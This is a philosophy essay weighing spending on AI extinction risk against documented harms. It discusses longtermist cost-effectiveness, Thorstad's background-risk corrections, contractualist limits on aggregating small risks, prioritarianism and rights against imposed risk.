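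A billion dollars spent on bednets saves about 250,000 lives. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, as the present-people argument does, a billion dollars of AI safety work would have to cut the chance of extinction by one in 32,000 to save as many in expectation. If 10^14 future lives are at stake, a cut of one in 400 million is enough, and with the larger estimates of future lives almost any reduction would do.

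Shulman and Thornley therefore advise longtermists not to bring this argument to governments. Many people reject its central premise, that it is a terrible loss if future people never exist. A government that accepted the argument would also have reason to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, or pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley think a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass that analysis and each further measure adds less. In their example, safer laboratories would halve the chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and better detection would halve the chance that it then destroys civilisation.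 If the total risk is 1 percent, either measure alone reduces it by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the second reduces it by only another 0.25.

Longtermism plays a smaller role in this argument. If its advocates persuaded Americans to contribute $5 a year each for refuges that would help survivors rebuild, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on the refuges and still follow its citizens' wishes.

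### Why constant danger shrinks the future

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts most of the longtermists' moral assumptions but disputes their arithmetic. His paper *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model that Ord devised, in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction.

If the risk is 20 percent a century, a humanity that gets through the present century can expect five centuries on average, counting this one. In general it can expect 1/*r* centuries, so the amount at stake in this century's survival is *v*/*r*. The value of a measure that affects only this century is the cut in risk multiplied by that stake:

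- Halving a 20 percent risk removes 10 percentage points, and the stake is 5*v*, so the measure is worth 0.5*v*.
- Halving a 2 percent risk removes 1 point, and the stake is 50*v*, so the measure is again worth 0.5*v*.

Halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is 2 percent or 20 percent, but a cut of a fixed size is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting it by one percentage point is worth 0.5*v* at 2 percent and 0.05*v* at 20 percent. This is because, when background risk is high, a humanity that escapes one threat will probably soon succumb to another. People who believe that civilisation is in extreme danger therefore have less reason to think its future is astronomically valuable.

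Under the model, the longtermist figure is much closer to the present-people one. With 10 billion people in each century, 5*v* is 50 billion lives, about six times the number alive today. That is still a large addition, but far smaller than the 10^16 in Bostrom's example. The danger in later centuries does not affect the present-people argument, which counts only people who would be dead by then anyway.

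Thorstad then looks for assumptions that would restore the astronomical figures. One is that later centuries will be more valuable than ours because more people will live in them, and live better. The value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth then depends on how fast that value grows:

| How the value of a century changes | 20% risk per century | 0.2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
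| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5*v* | 50*v* |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5*v* | 49,950*v* |

Growth makes the future enormous only if the risk is already low. If the risk is 20 percent per century, even a measure that cut it by a tenth in every future century would be worth only 0.56*v*.

A more promising assumption is that we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk will fall to almost nothing. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16*v*. That value falls to 2.8*v* if the danger lasts ten centuries, and back to 0.1*v* if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 percent daily chance of death for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly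 die whatever they do and should try to enjoy the time left.

Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that the danger would end because humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall in risk of a hundredfold or more. He takes an economic argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies care less about additional consumption and more about safety, so they will eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that engineered pathogens and rogue AI come from advancing technology more than from consumption, and that each country would rather let others pay for safety.

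Some longtermists think that well-controlled AI would end the time of perils by managing every other threat. If they are right, surviving the arrival of AI, unlike surviving other risks, would make all later centuries safer. Thorstad sets aside this possibility, the one that matters most for AI, saying the question is too large for one paper. His results therefore leave open the scenario that many people who worry about AI rely on.

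Longtermists can also reply that nobody has to be confident that we live in a time of perils. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that such a period lasts two centuries before risk falls to 0.1 percent. The expected value is then about 1.7*v*, seventeen times the value without a time of perils. Nearly all of it again comes from the most optimistic scenario. Any defender of the astronomical figures therefore has to face the problem of fanaticism, which is whether anyone should act on an unlikely scenario because its payoff is so large.

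### Errors in the published sums

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to the calculations that longtermists cite. He thinks Bostrom's claim about a millionth of a percentage point is misleading, though not strictly false, because it concerns the risk over the whole future. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must be below about two in a million in every century, around 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. The reduction looks tiny only because Bostrom states it as a total over 10 million centuries, nearly all of them beyond our influence.

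Another error is ignoring background risk. In 2017 the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1 percent. In one of their models, each additional year of human life cost $18 to $50, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20 percent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumes that the programme affects only the present century, it rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. A rich government might still pay that, but the programme would no longer be more cost-effective than bednets.

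Thorstad's last correction concerns population. The longtermists base their totals on how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, whereas demographers estimate how many children people are likely to have. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. If they settle at 1.66 children per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will be born, according to one projection. Thorstad acknowledges that such long projections may be wrong, and he doesn't discuss digital beings. The largest longtermist totals come from those two possibilities.

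The corrections weaken the case for AI safety less than the case for biosecurity. In the corrected biosecurity model, the risk of biological extinction is about one in 10,000 a century, so cutting it by 1 percent removes very little risk. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10 percent, about a thousand times higher. At that level, the same corrected formula implies that a $250 billion programme that cut the AI risk by 1 percent of its level would cost about $50 for each year of life, half the price of the best charities. Background risk lowers the value of every reduction, but when one threat makes up half of the total risk, there is far more to remove. The comparison depends on Ord's estimate and on the assumption that $250 billion would achieve the 1 percent reduction.

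### Whether survival should be the only aim

Longtermists also disagree about how best to benefit the future. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and a co-author reject this rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). In their example, there is a 1 percent chance that terrorists will kill everyone with advanced biological weapons, and a strong world government would reduce that chance to zero. The government would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, and would reduce the value of every later century by 5 percent. Maxipok favours the world government, even though this gives up 5 percent of the future's value to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing all of it.

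Following the rule would be reasonable if every likely future were either close to the best possible or close to worthless, since only the chance of a good future would then matter. MacAskill and his co-author consider several reasons to think futures divide this way. One is that any decent civilisation may eventually discover what is right and do it, but they reply that a dictator might learn what is right and not care. Another is that there may be a limit on how good the world can be, so that any happy civilisation is already near it. They doubt that there is a similar limit on how bad things can get, and without one, futures could still differ enormously in how terrible they are. A third is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than any other. They are undecided about this, but they point out that different groups may control different parts of the future, and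 a world in which a third of the resources go to good purposes is neither perfect nor worthless.

Their own view faces a difficulty, because most things people do today will make no difference in a thousand years. They reply that some decisions in this century may become permanent, such as who controls the first AI that matches human abilities, what rights digital beings have, and how nations divide up space. So they want longtermists to work on spreading power widely and putting expiry dates into major treaties, as well as on preventing extinction. This brings longtermists closer to people who worry about who controls AI now, but it gives little support to repairing documented harms as such. Compensating a family in Rotterdam for a false accusation of fraud is worth doing for the family's sake, but no one knows how it will affect the distant future.

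### How much risk the money removes

These disputes don't affect the present-people argument, because it makes no claims about later centuries, other planets or the value of creating happy people. Shulman and Thornley are right that this makes it much easier to defend in a democracy. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and who thinks there is a several percent chance that AI will kill most of them within ten years, has an ordinary reason to want governments to spend billions on preventing it. Whether adding up billions of small risk reductions is the right way to treat individual people is a separate moral question.

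The weak point is Δ*p*, how much the money lowers the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1 points with a thought experiment about a huge number of worlds that match our evidence about this one. They claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. They call this a low bar, and for pandemics they can point to vaccines and to laboratory leaks that better procedures might have stopped. For AI, the thought experiment makes the assumption easier to picture but provides no evidence for it.

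In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from the same sum. The comparison is rough, since their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war. Both papers are careful, but their figures are guesses about quantities nobody has measured, and the gap between them is large enough to decide whether the spending is worthwhile.

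Spending on safety could also do harm. For example, Thorstad says some of the people most worried about extinction oppose research on deflecting asteroids, because the same technology could steer one towards Earth. If a safety programme can raise the risk as well as lower it, a cautious estimate of Δ*p* has to allow for negative values.

Two people who accept Hubinger's 10 percent estimate of the total risk could still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much $10 billion would reduce it, depending on whether they think researchers are close to knowing how to control advanced AI or have barely started. If the money lowered the risk by one in 1,000, it would be among the best investments any government has made, but if it lowered the risk by only one in a million, it would return about six cents on the dollar by Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures.

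## Identified victims, statistical lives and the limits of adding up claims

Knowing exactly how far a programme reduces risk would not settle whether it is right to add up tiny benefits to millions of people and weigh the total against one person's death. Philosophers who doubt that this is right often start from an example in T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him agonising shocks. Freeing him would mean taking the station off the air for fifteen minutes while a large audience is watching a World Cup match with an hour left to run. Waiting for the match to end would prolong his pain but not worsen his injury.

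Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. If we added up the viewers' annoyance, a large enough audience would outweigh his hour of agony, but nobody suffers that total. Each viewer misses fifteen minutes of football, and the ten-millionth viewer's loss does not make the first viewer's any worse. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that most people share Scanlon's conviction. More people probably agree that we should prevent one death rather than any number of mild headaches.

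### Comparing claims one at a time

Scanlon's contractualism bases morality on what people can justify to one another. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People may object only to how a principle would burden them personally, and they may not combine their objections. This leads to pairwise comparison, in which the decision-maker weighs one person's claim against another's. Everyone who would lose from an option has a claim against it, which is stronger the more they would lose. The decision-maker picks the option for which the strongest individual claim against it is weakest.

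Applied strictly, the method has trouble accounting for how many people are affected. If a lifeboat can reach either one drowning swimmer or two others, the strongest claim on each side is the same. Scanlon replies that the second of the two could complain that a rescuer who ignored numbers was choosing as if that person were not there. This argument breaks a tie, but it does not help when the harms differ slightly. Francis (2024) points out in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that a strict ban on adding claims stops us from saying that sparing a million people one broken leg each is better than sparing one person two broken legs.

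Many philosophers therefore prefer a compromise that Voorhoeve calls "Aggregate Relevant Claims" (*How should we aggregate competing claims?*, 2014). A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We ignore irrelevant claims, add up the rest, and choose the option that satisfies the larger total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against paralysis 60 and a claim against a headache 0.01. Suppose also that a claim must be at least a fifth as strong as its strongest rival to be relevant. Two people facing paralysis then outweigh one facing death, by 120 to 100. A million headaches would add up to 10,000, but none of them reaches the threshold of 20, so we ignore them.

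Voorhoeve bases the threshold on how far people may favour themselves. You may refuse to give up your legs to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse to put up with a headache. If it would be wrong to protect yourself at the stranger's expense, it would also be wrong to press your claim against the stranger's when a third person is deciding whom to help.

### Ten patients or a hundred million citizens

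The philosopher Emma Curran uses these ideas to challenge spending on AI catastrophe. In the main example of Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients, all of whom will die without it. Or he can fund AI security research in a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk. Its expected value is

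100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives,

against ten for the treatment. Curran's target is longtermism, but everyone in her example is alive already. If her argument works, it also threatens the case for AI safety that counts only present people.

Curran first judges the choice ex ante, by each person's prospects. Treatment takes each patient from certain death to almost certain survival, while the research improves each citizen's chance of survival by one in two million. Under pairwise comparison, the patients' claims are much stronger. The relevant claims view could still support the research if a one-in-two-million chance of death is relevant to certain death, but she thinks it is not. She imagines that Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, and most people would say he must cross anyway. She argues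 that if Harry may not let the child die to avoid a tiny risk to himself, the citizens may not insist on avoiding their own tiny risks when the patients would die as a result.

The ex post test, which looks at outcomes, usually favours unidentified people more than the ex ante test does. A published *Summary* of an earlier version of Curran's paper gives an example. Bernard is ill and needs all five doses of a medicine. Five healthy people could each take one dose as a vaccine, and without it exactly one of them will fall ill and die. Ex ante, Bernard faces certain death and each of the others a one-in-five chance, so he should get the medicine. Ex post, one person dies whatever we do, and the two deaths count equally. Curran argues that the ex post test still does not favour Arthur's research, which would save fifty lives in expectation, because an AI catastrophe would strike everyone at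 once.

### Many small accidents and one large one

Suppose instead that each citizen's risk is independent, as with road accidents. Without the research, about 100 people will die, almost certainly between 60 and 140. With it, about 50 will die. Nobody can name the people the research would save, but they are as real as the ten patients. Arthur could honestly tell the patients that if he treated them, about 50 other people would die whom he could have saved. Curran accepts that the ex post test would then favour the research.

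If all the citizens depend on a single event, either 100 million people die or none do, and the chance that the research makes the difference is one in two million. Arthur can no longer tell the patients that he expects anyone else to die if he treats them, since he is almost certain that nobody will. Instead of fifty claims against near-certain death, there are now 100 million claims, each discounted to one two-millionth of its full strength. Compared one to one, each is much weaker than a patient's claim, and on Curran's account they are all too weak to be relevant.

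| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by the research | 50 | 50 |
| Cut in each citizen's risk | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Chance that the research saves anybody | almost 100% | 1 in 2 million |
| Curran's ex ante verdict | treat the patients | treat the patients |
| Curran's ex post verdict | fund the research | treat the patients |

The verdict depends on whether we discount claims for improbability before or after judging their relevance. Curran discounts first. If we judged relevance first, a possible death would clearly be relevant to a certain one, and the discounted claims would then add up to fifty lives against ten. Curran objects with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but put the only inhabitant of a remote island at a tiny risk from a falling plane. On that approach, the islander's possible death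 would make the passengers' convenience irrelevant, and it would be wrong for any airline to use the route.

Her argument does not depend on a low starting risk. Even if catastrophe were likely, she says, each person's claim would be weak as long as the money could reduce the risk only slightly. The argument would not apply if the money could greatly reduce a large risk.

Curran's argument has an awkward consequence, which *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* discusses. In one example, a volcano above a city of 10 million people has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the same money could treat one dying patient called Donald. By Curran's reasoning both tests favour Donald, yet most people think a government should protect the city. She admits that this is hard to accept,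 but answers that governments can justify whole programmes of disaster protection because, over many projects, they can expect to save somebody.

How much this helps depends on the size of each risk and the number of projects. If each project removed a 0.05 percent risk to a city, a government would need nearly 1,400 independent projects before it was more likely than not that one of them had saved a city. Floods and earthquakes are common enough that a national programme against them would easily meet this standard. A catastrophe that kills everyone can happen only once, so there is no long run of AI catastrophes over which a safety programme could expect to succeed. But Curran's reply leaves it unclear what counts as one programme. If a government put AI safety and flood defences under one disaster budget, it could expect that budget to save lives, though combining them would not make the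 AI research more useful.

### Victims without names

Curran's ten patients are people Arthur could visit in hospital. In his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", the economist Thomas Schelling observed that if a small girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, strangers will send money. If a shortage of tax revenue lets hospitals decline and slightly more patients die, hardly anyone will weep or donate. Psychologists call this stronger response to identified people the identifiable victim effect, and philosophers disagree about whether it is only a bias. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (Daniels, 2012) treats this as a question on which reasonable people can differ.

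The question arises in HIV policy, because antiretroviral drugs both keep infected people alive and can prevent new infections. When there is too little money for both uses, some ethicists would spend it wherever it saves more lives, even if some patients go untreated. The philosopher Johann Frick sees a reason to favour treatment, because a patient without drugs faces near-certain death and so has a stronger claim than an uninfected person, whose risk is much smaller. But he doesn't think this settles the matter, because we also have reasons to promote people's wellbeing, and these may favour prevention.

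Frick's essay appeared in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, a 2015 volume edited by Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal. In the same book, Michael Otsuka argued that when a policy is almost certain to kill somebody, the victim will be a real person, and not knowing who it will be is no reason to treat that death as a collection of small risks. This reply is strong when the risks are independent, but much weaker against Curran's shared risk, where there will probably be no victim at all.

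It can also be hard to say who the statistical victims are, even afterwards. *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare 2012) starts from the observation that wrongdoers often wrong a particular person, for example by feeding them contaminated meat or ignoring their SOS. Statistical deaths fit this pattern badly. Suppose a carmaker decides against a safer seat belt, and fifty more people die over the next decade. Fitting the safer belt would have slightly changed when people set out, and so who crashed. There may be nobody we can say the safer belt would have saved. The carmaker still seems to have done wrong, which gives us a reason to doubt that morality consists only of claims held by particular people.

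Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would discount a claim for objective risk, meaning chance in the world, but not for our ignorance of the facts. If one of the five healthy people in Bernard's case is already infected, that person is certain to die without the medicine, whether or not anyone knows it, and on Steuwer's approach has as strong a claim as Bernard. Much of the uncertainty about AI seems to be ignorance of this kind. It may already be settled whether today's training methods would give a powerful system dangerous aims, though nobody knows the answer. If so, it is unclear how much Steuwer's approach would discount anyone's claim to protection.

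### If contractualism, then bednets

The fullest attempt to turn these ideas into advice for donors is Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a 2023 post by Bob Fischer and an anonymous colleague. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Their argument has three steps:

1. We should prevent a few grave harms before any number of tiny ones, as in Jones's case.
2. What holds for grave and tiny harms also holds for large and tiny risks of the same harm. If Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1 percent chance each, we should probably save Amy, although the 200 have more expected deaths among them.
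3. Bednets cut some people's risk of death by far more than work on extinction cuts anybody's.

A contractualist donor should therefore prefer bednets. Future people do not change this, because any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist and so has a very weak claim. Marina Moreno had reached a similar conclusion about longtermism in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022). Fischer and his colleague accept that the third step could fail for AI. If AI is likely enough to kill people alive today, and donors can reduce that risk enough, AI safety is the better choice on contractualist grounds too. They doubt that most people should believe both conditions hold.

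Critics in the comments argued that the reasoning also defeats the case for bednets. Suppose Mary has a rare disease that will certainly kill her, and a cure would cost a billion dollars, or about $3 from every American. Her claim to life outweighs any one American's claim to $3, so everyone must pay. But $3 is roughly the price of a bednet. Each person who receives a net avoids only a small chance of death, so Mary's claim outweighs each of theirs too, and the billion dollars goes to her instead of to nets that would save tens of thousands of children or more.

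Fischer welcomed one suggested reply, that any chance of death is relevant to any other, so many small chances can together outweigh Mary's claim. This saves the case for bednets, but it also brings back the case for AI research, because the small chances of death faced by Arthur's 100 million citizens become relevant too, and fifty expected lives outweigh ten. To favour bednets over both Mary and AI safety, a contractualist needs a threshold below the benefit of a bednet and above that of AI research, and a reason for putting it there.

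The argument also gives less support to work on documented AI harms than it first appears to. Most spending on these harms protects statistical lives, such as those of the million patients treated with the faulty hospital tool, which kills one in 100,000. Rethink Priorities reports a common assumption that work on extinction risk might reduce it by one in 10,000. If AI safety work could reduce the risk by that much for everyone alive, each person's ex ante claim to it would be ten times stronger than a patient's claim to the hospital repair. The ex post test favors the repair, because the patients' risks are independent and about ten of them will almost certainly die. Anyone who wants contractualism to support work on documented harms has to choose the ex post test or restrict the argument to people already in danger, such as a defendant whom police are about to jail on a false match.

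### The price of refusing to add

The ex ante test can approve policies under which someone is certain to die, and sometimes that seems right. Frick gives the example of a vaccine that protects 100 million children from a serious disease but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of them. Vaccination is in every child's interest beforehand, yet about 100 children will die. An ex post theory that gives priority to the worst-off victim seems to forbid the programme. Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, argues for going ahead because it is fine to do what is best for one child given the risks, and vaccinating a whole population is just doing that many times.

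The ex ante verdict is much harder to accept in another of Curran's cases. Exactly one person in a population of a million will die of a disease unless everyone takes a pill that causes nausea. For each person, the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death, so nobody has an ex ante claim to the pill. On the ex ante view, then, nobody takes it, and one person dies so that the others can avoid nausea.

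*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante test also has trouble justifying compensation. If a practice was in everyone's interest beforehand, it is hard to explain why those it later harms are owed anything. For example, if facial recognition made every resident of a city safer on balance, the test would approve it, and someone in Angela Lipps's position would need some other ground for demanding compensation.

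Refusing to add claims can also lead to a great many deaths. One commenter on the Rethink Priorities post imagined two missiles, of which we can stop only one. One will kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and the other will certainly kill 1,000 people in the world's large cities, but nobody can tell who. Each city dweller's risk is tiny, so under the ex ante test we should save Bob. Fischer called this problem bad but not a dealbreaker, since every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere. He uses contractualism as one of several theories, so a donor who gives it any weight would not put everything into preventing extinction. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) concludes that contractualists should switch to the ex post test. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, thinks the ex ante test captures something important about helping those most at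 risk, though it may not be a complete ethics of risk.

Frick avoids the verdict about Bob by counting reasons of wellbeing alongside people's individual claims. Francis thinks the same problem then arises for reasons of wellbeing. If we may freely add them up, they will sometimes favor curing headaches over preventing a death. If we restrict them to rule this out, we already have a complete theory of when to add and no longer need the claims.

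Francis also argues directly against Curran. Suppose a random draw will kill exactly 800 of 8 million New Yorkers, and we can either stop it or save Ted, a Californian, from certain death. Surely we should save the 800. The relevant claims view allows this only if each New Yorker's one-in-10,000 risk is relevant to Ted's certain death. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all 8 million will die together. Each New Yorker's risk is the same, and Francis holds that the strength of one person's claim cannot depend on what happens to other people. The New Yorkers' claims must therefore still be relevant, and enough of them can outweigh certain deaths. In Arthur's case, this argument supports the research.

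A defender of the ex ante test can resist this at the start by insisting on saving Ted, as Steuwer seems willing to do. Curran could reject the later step, since her ex post test discounts a claim more heavily when there will probably be no victim. But this heavier discount is her weak point, because people who reject adding up claims usually do so out of a wish to consider each person separately, and the two cases look the same to any one New Yorker.

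Francis's own theory separates whether a claim counts from whether it can make other claims irrelevant. A small risk of death can always be weighed against a certain death, because the person at risk could lose just as much. But it cannot make lesser claims irrelevant, so the islander's tiny risk does not require us to ground the planes. The theory is less appealing when the risk of a serious harm is spread across many people. Suppose one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless we act, and we could instead spare everyone in Texas a migraine. If the migraines add up to more than a death, the theory implies that we should prevent the migraines.

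Francis defends this result by pointing to things we already accept. Making in-flight entertainment systems causes air pollution, which by a rough estimate kills 100 to 330 people a year. Few people think airlines must remove the screens, though many would if the same deaths fell on known individuals with a rare allergy. Even those who dislike the result about migraines may find it easier to accept than leaving a thousand people to die to save Bob. Expected deaths therefore remain a reasonable guide to spending money on AI when lives are at stake on both sides, perhaps with extra weight for people already known to be in danger.

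## Priority to the worse off, rights against risk, and the duty to repair

Counting expected deaths leaves out how well people's lives have gone so far, who put them in danger and whether anyone owes them anything. People who want to prioritise documented harms often appeal to these considerations, because many of the victims were poor or belonged to groups that institutions had long treated badly, but the moral theories behind the appeal do not always favour those victims.

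### Priority to the worse off

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) called the first of these theories the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." This differs from valuing equality, because a prioritarian cares about a poor person's own low level of welfare, whether or not anyone else is rich. In the same way, people high on a mountain struggle to breathe because of the altitude, and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to admit that it would be in one way an improvement if the rich lost everything and nobody gained, but a prioritarian does not.

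The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formula:

value of an outcome = *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ)

Each *w* is one person's welfare over a whole life. The function *g* always increases with welfare, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. If *g* is the square root, for example, raising someone from 10 to 20 adds 4.472 − 3.162 = 1.310, while raising someone from 80 to 90 adds 9.487 − 8.944 = 0.543. The same ten units count about 2.4 times as much for the worse-off person.

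Much depends on how sharply the curve bends. Parfit borrows a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a family can move to a city, where a sick child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where a healthy child would flourish. The healthy child's welfare would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the sick child's would be 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. Total welfare is higher in the suburb, 34 to 30. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the sick child, but adding the square roots of the welfare levels still puts the suburb ahead, 8 to 7.63. A much more sharply bending function, such as −1/*w*, puts the city slightly ahead. Parfit says we must use our judgement about how much priority to give the worse off, and he accepts that large enough benefits to the better off can outweigh smaller benefits to them.

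Moderate priority can therefore settle close comparisons but rarely lopsided ones. If we add up the square roots of people's welfare, a unit of welfare counts sixteen times as much for one person as for another only if the first has 1/256 of the second's welfare. Greaves and MacAskill think the longtermist case survives giving priority to the worse off, and the arithmetic explains why. If future people are better off than we are, a prioritarian will count benefits to them for less, but a sixteenfold discount hardly matters when estimates of their number start at 10^14.

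The victims of documented harms are also not necessarily the worst off, because someone who dies young has had little of anything. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) discusses a drug that could give ten more healthy years either to a patient of 20 or to one of 70. If each healthy year is worth one unit and we take the square root of each patient's lifetime total, the younger patient's ten years count about 1.7 times as much, since they extend a life from 20 to 30 rather than from 70 to 80. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about two billion children. A child who died in it at the age of ten would have had a much worse life overall than almost any adult whom police have jailed on a false match. Priority to the worse off favours the poor families whom the Dutch authorities ruined over better-off people with similar losses, but it gives no reason to ignore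 catastrophe.

### Who is worse off when the outcome is uncertain

Prioritarians disagree about how to apply the formula to risks. Ex post prioritarians add up the transformed welfare in each possible outcome and then average the totals by probability. Ex ante prioritarians first work out the welfare each person can expect, and only then apply the function. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, derive what each version makes a small cut in the risk of death worth. With square roots, a life worth 100 and death worth 0, their formulas give these values:

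| | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| Saving one person from certain death | 10 | 10 |
| Removing a 1-in-1,000 risk of death from each of 1,000 people | 10 | 5 |

Both measures save one life in expectation. Ex ante, each of the thousand people can expect 99.9 units of welfare, so the extra 0.1 goes to someone already well off and counts for little. Ex post, whoever dies ends up with nothing, and preventing that counts in full. The ex ante version therefore favours identified victims and gives less weight to catastrophic risk, as long as each person's risk is small.

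The difference is a fixed discount, whereas pairwise comparison can ignore small risks altogether. Emma Curran describes a choice between saving ten dying patients and doing research that saves fifty lives in expectation. The ex ante version with square roots counts the fifty lives as 25, which is still more than ten. With tenth roots, a much stronger form of priority, it counts them as five and so favors saving the patients.

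Neither version gives extra weight to deaths that happen together. Suppose that either exactly one of two people will die, or there is an even chance that both will die and an even chance that neither will. With a life worth 100, whose square root is 10, the first case totals 10 for certain, and the second averages 0 and 20, which is also 10. Adler and colleagues show that a planner can be averse to catastrophe by applying a second concave function to the total for each outcome. Taking the square root of each total before averaging gives 3.16 for the first case and 2.24 for the second, so the shared risk is worse. Curran's ex post test has the opposite effect, because it discounts claims more heavily when everyone's fate depends on one event. The public seems to want neither adjustment. Surveys cited in the paper found little support for spending more to prevent a death in a disaster than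 a death in an ordinary accident.

Each version also has an unwelcome consequence, and no prioritarian rule can avoid both. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a gamble with equal chances of leaving Carlie at 80 and Dave at 20, or the reverse, so each has an expected well-being of 50. If moral value is the square root of well-being, an ex post prioritarian would rather give each of them 46 for certain, although both have a higher expectation under the gamble. An ex ante prioritarian would choose the gamble, even though either outcome is worse by prioritarian standards than 46 each.

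The choice matters for AI because its developers say it brings large benefits as well as danger. In an invented case, advanced AI would either raise everyone's lifetime welfare from 64 to 100 or leave everyone with nothing. Each person would gain in expectation if the chance of success were above 64 percent. An ex post prioritarian using square roots would refuse unless it were above 80 percent, because losing what one already has counts for more than an equal gain. Between those figures, the prioritarian planner would reject a gamble that is in everyone's interest. People who dislike that result have a reason to prefer the ex ante version, while those who think a planner should be more careful with everyone's lives than each person is with their own may accept it.

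Sufficientarianism, a related view, holds that the most urgent aim is for everybody to have enough. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, point out that neither kind of prioritarian regards a very small chance of severe deprivation as a major concern. On their ex post sufficiency view, any such chance takes precedence over all benefits to people already above the threshold. Preventing either a catastrophe or the poverty that follows a false fraud accusation would therefore come before, say, making prosperous people's lives more convenient. Choosing between preventing the poverty and preventing the catastrophe would still require comparing expected shortfalls, which depend partly on probability and the number of people affected.

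### Rights against imposed risk

All these views would allow a company to endanger people if the total came out high enough. Defenders of rights deny that a good total is a sufficient excuse, but they have trouble explaining how a right against harm becomes a right against risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. If any chance is, hardly anything is permissible. Even lighting a gas stove to make coffee, in Judith Jarvis Thomson's example, puts the neighbours at a minute risk of dying in an explosion. If only actual harm violates rights, someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger violates no right of the stranger's when the gun fails to fire. Any threshold in between looks arbitrary, and imposing a risk below it on each person in a large population can still make it almost certain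 that somebody will die.

Thomson was sceptical of a general right against risk, as distinct from the right not to be harmed. Later writers have tried to explain what is wrong with imposing risk itself. John Oberdiek argues that it limits people's freedom by taking away safe options. A trap on your usual path makes that path unsafe even if you never step on the trap. Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He sets no numerical threshold, and allows the right to be overridden only when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, since people who could be hit by a car also benefit from cars, ambulances and deliveries, but playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger does not, because the stranger gains nothing from it.

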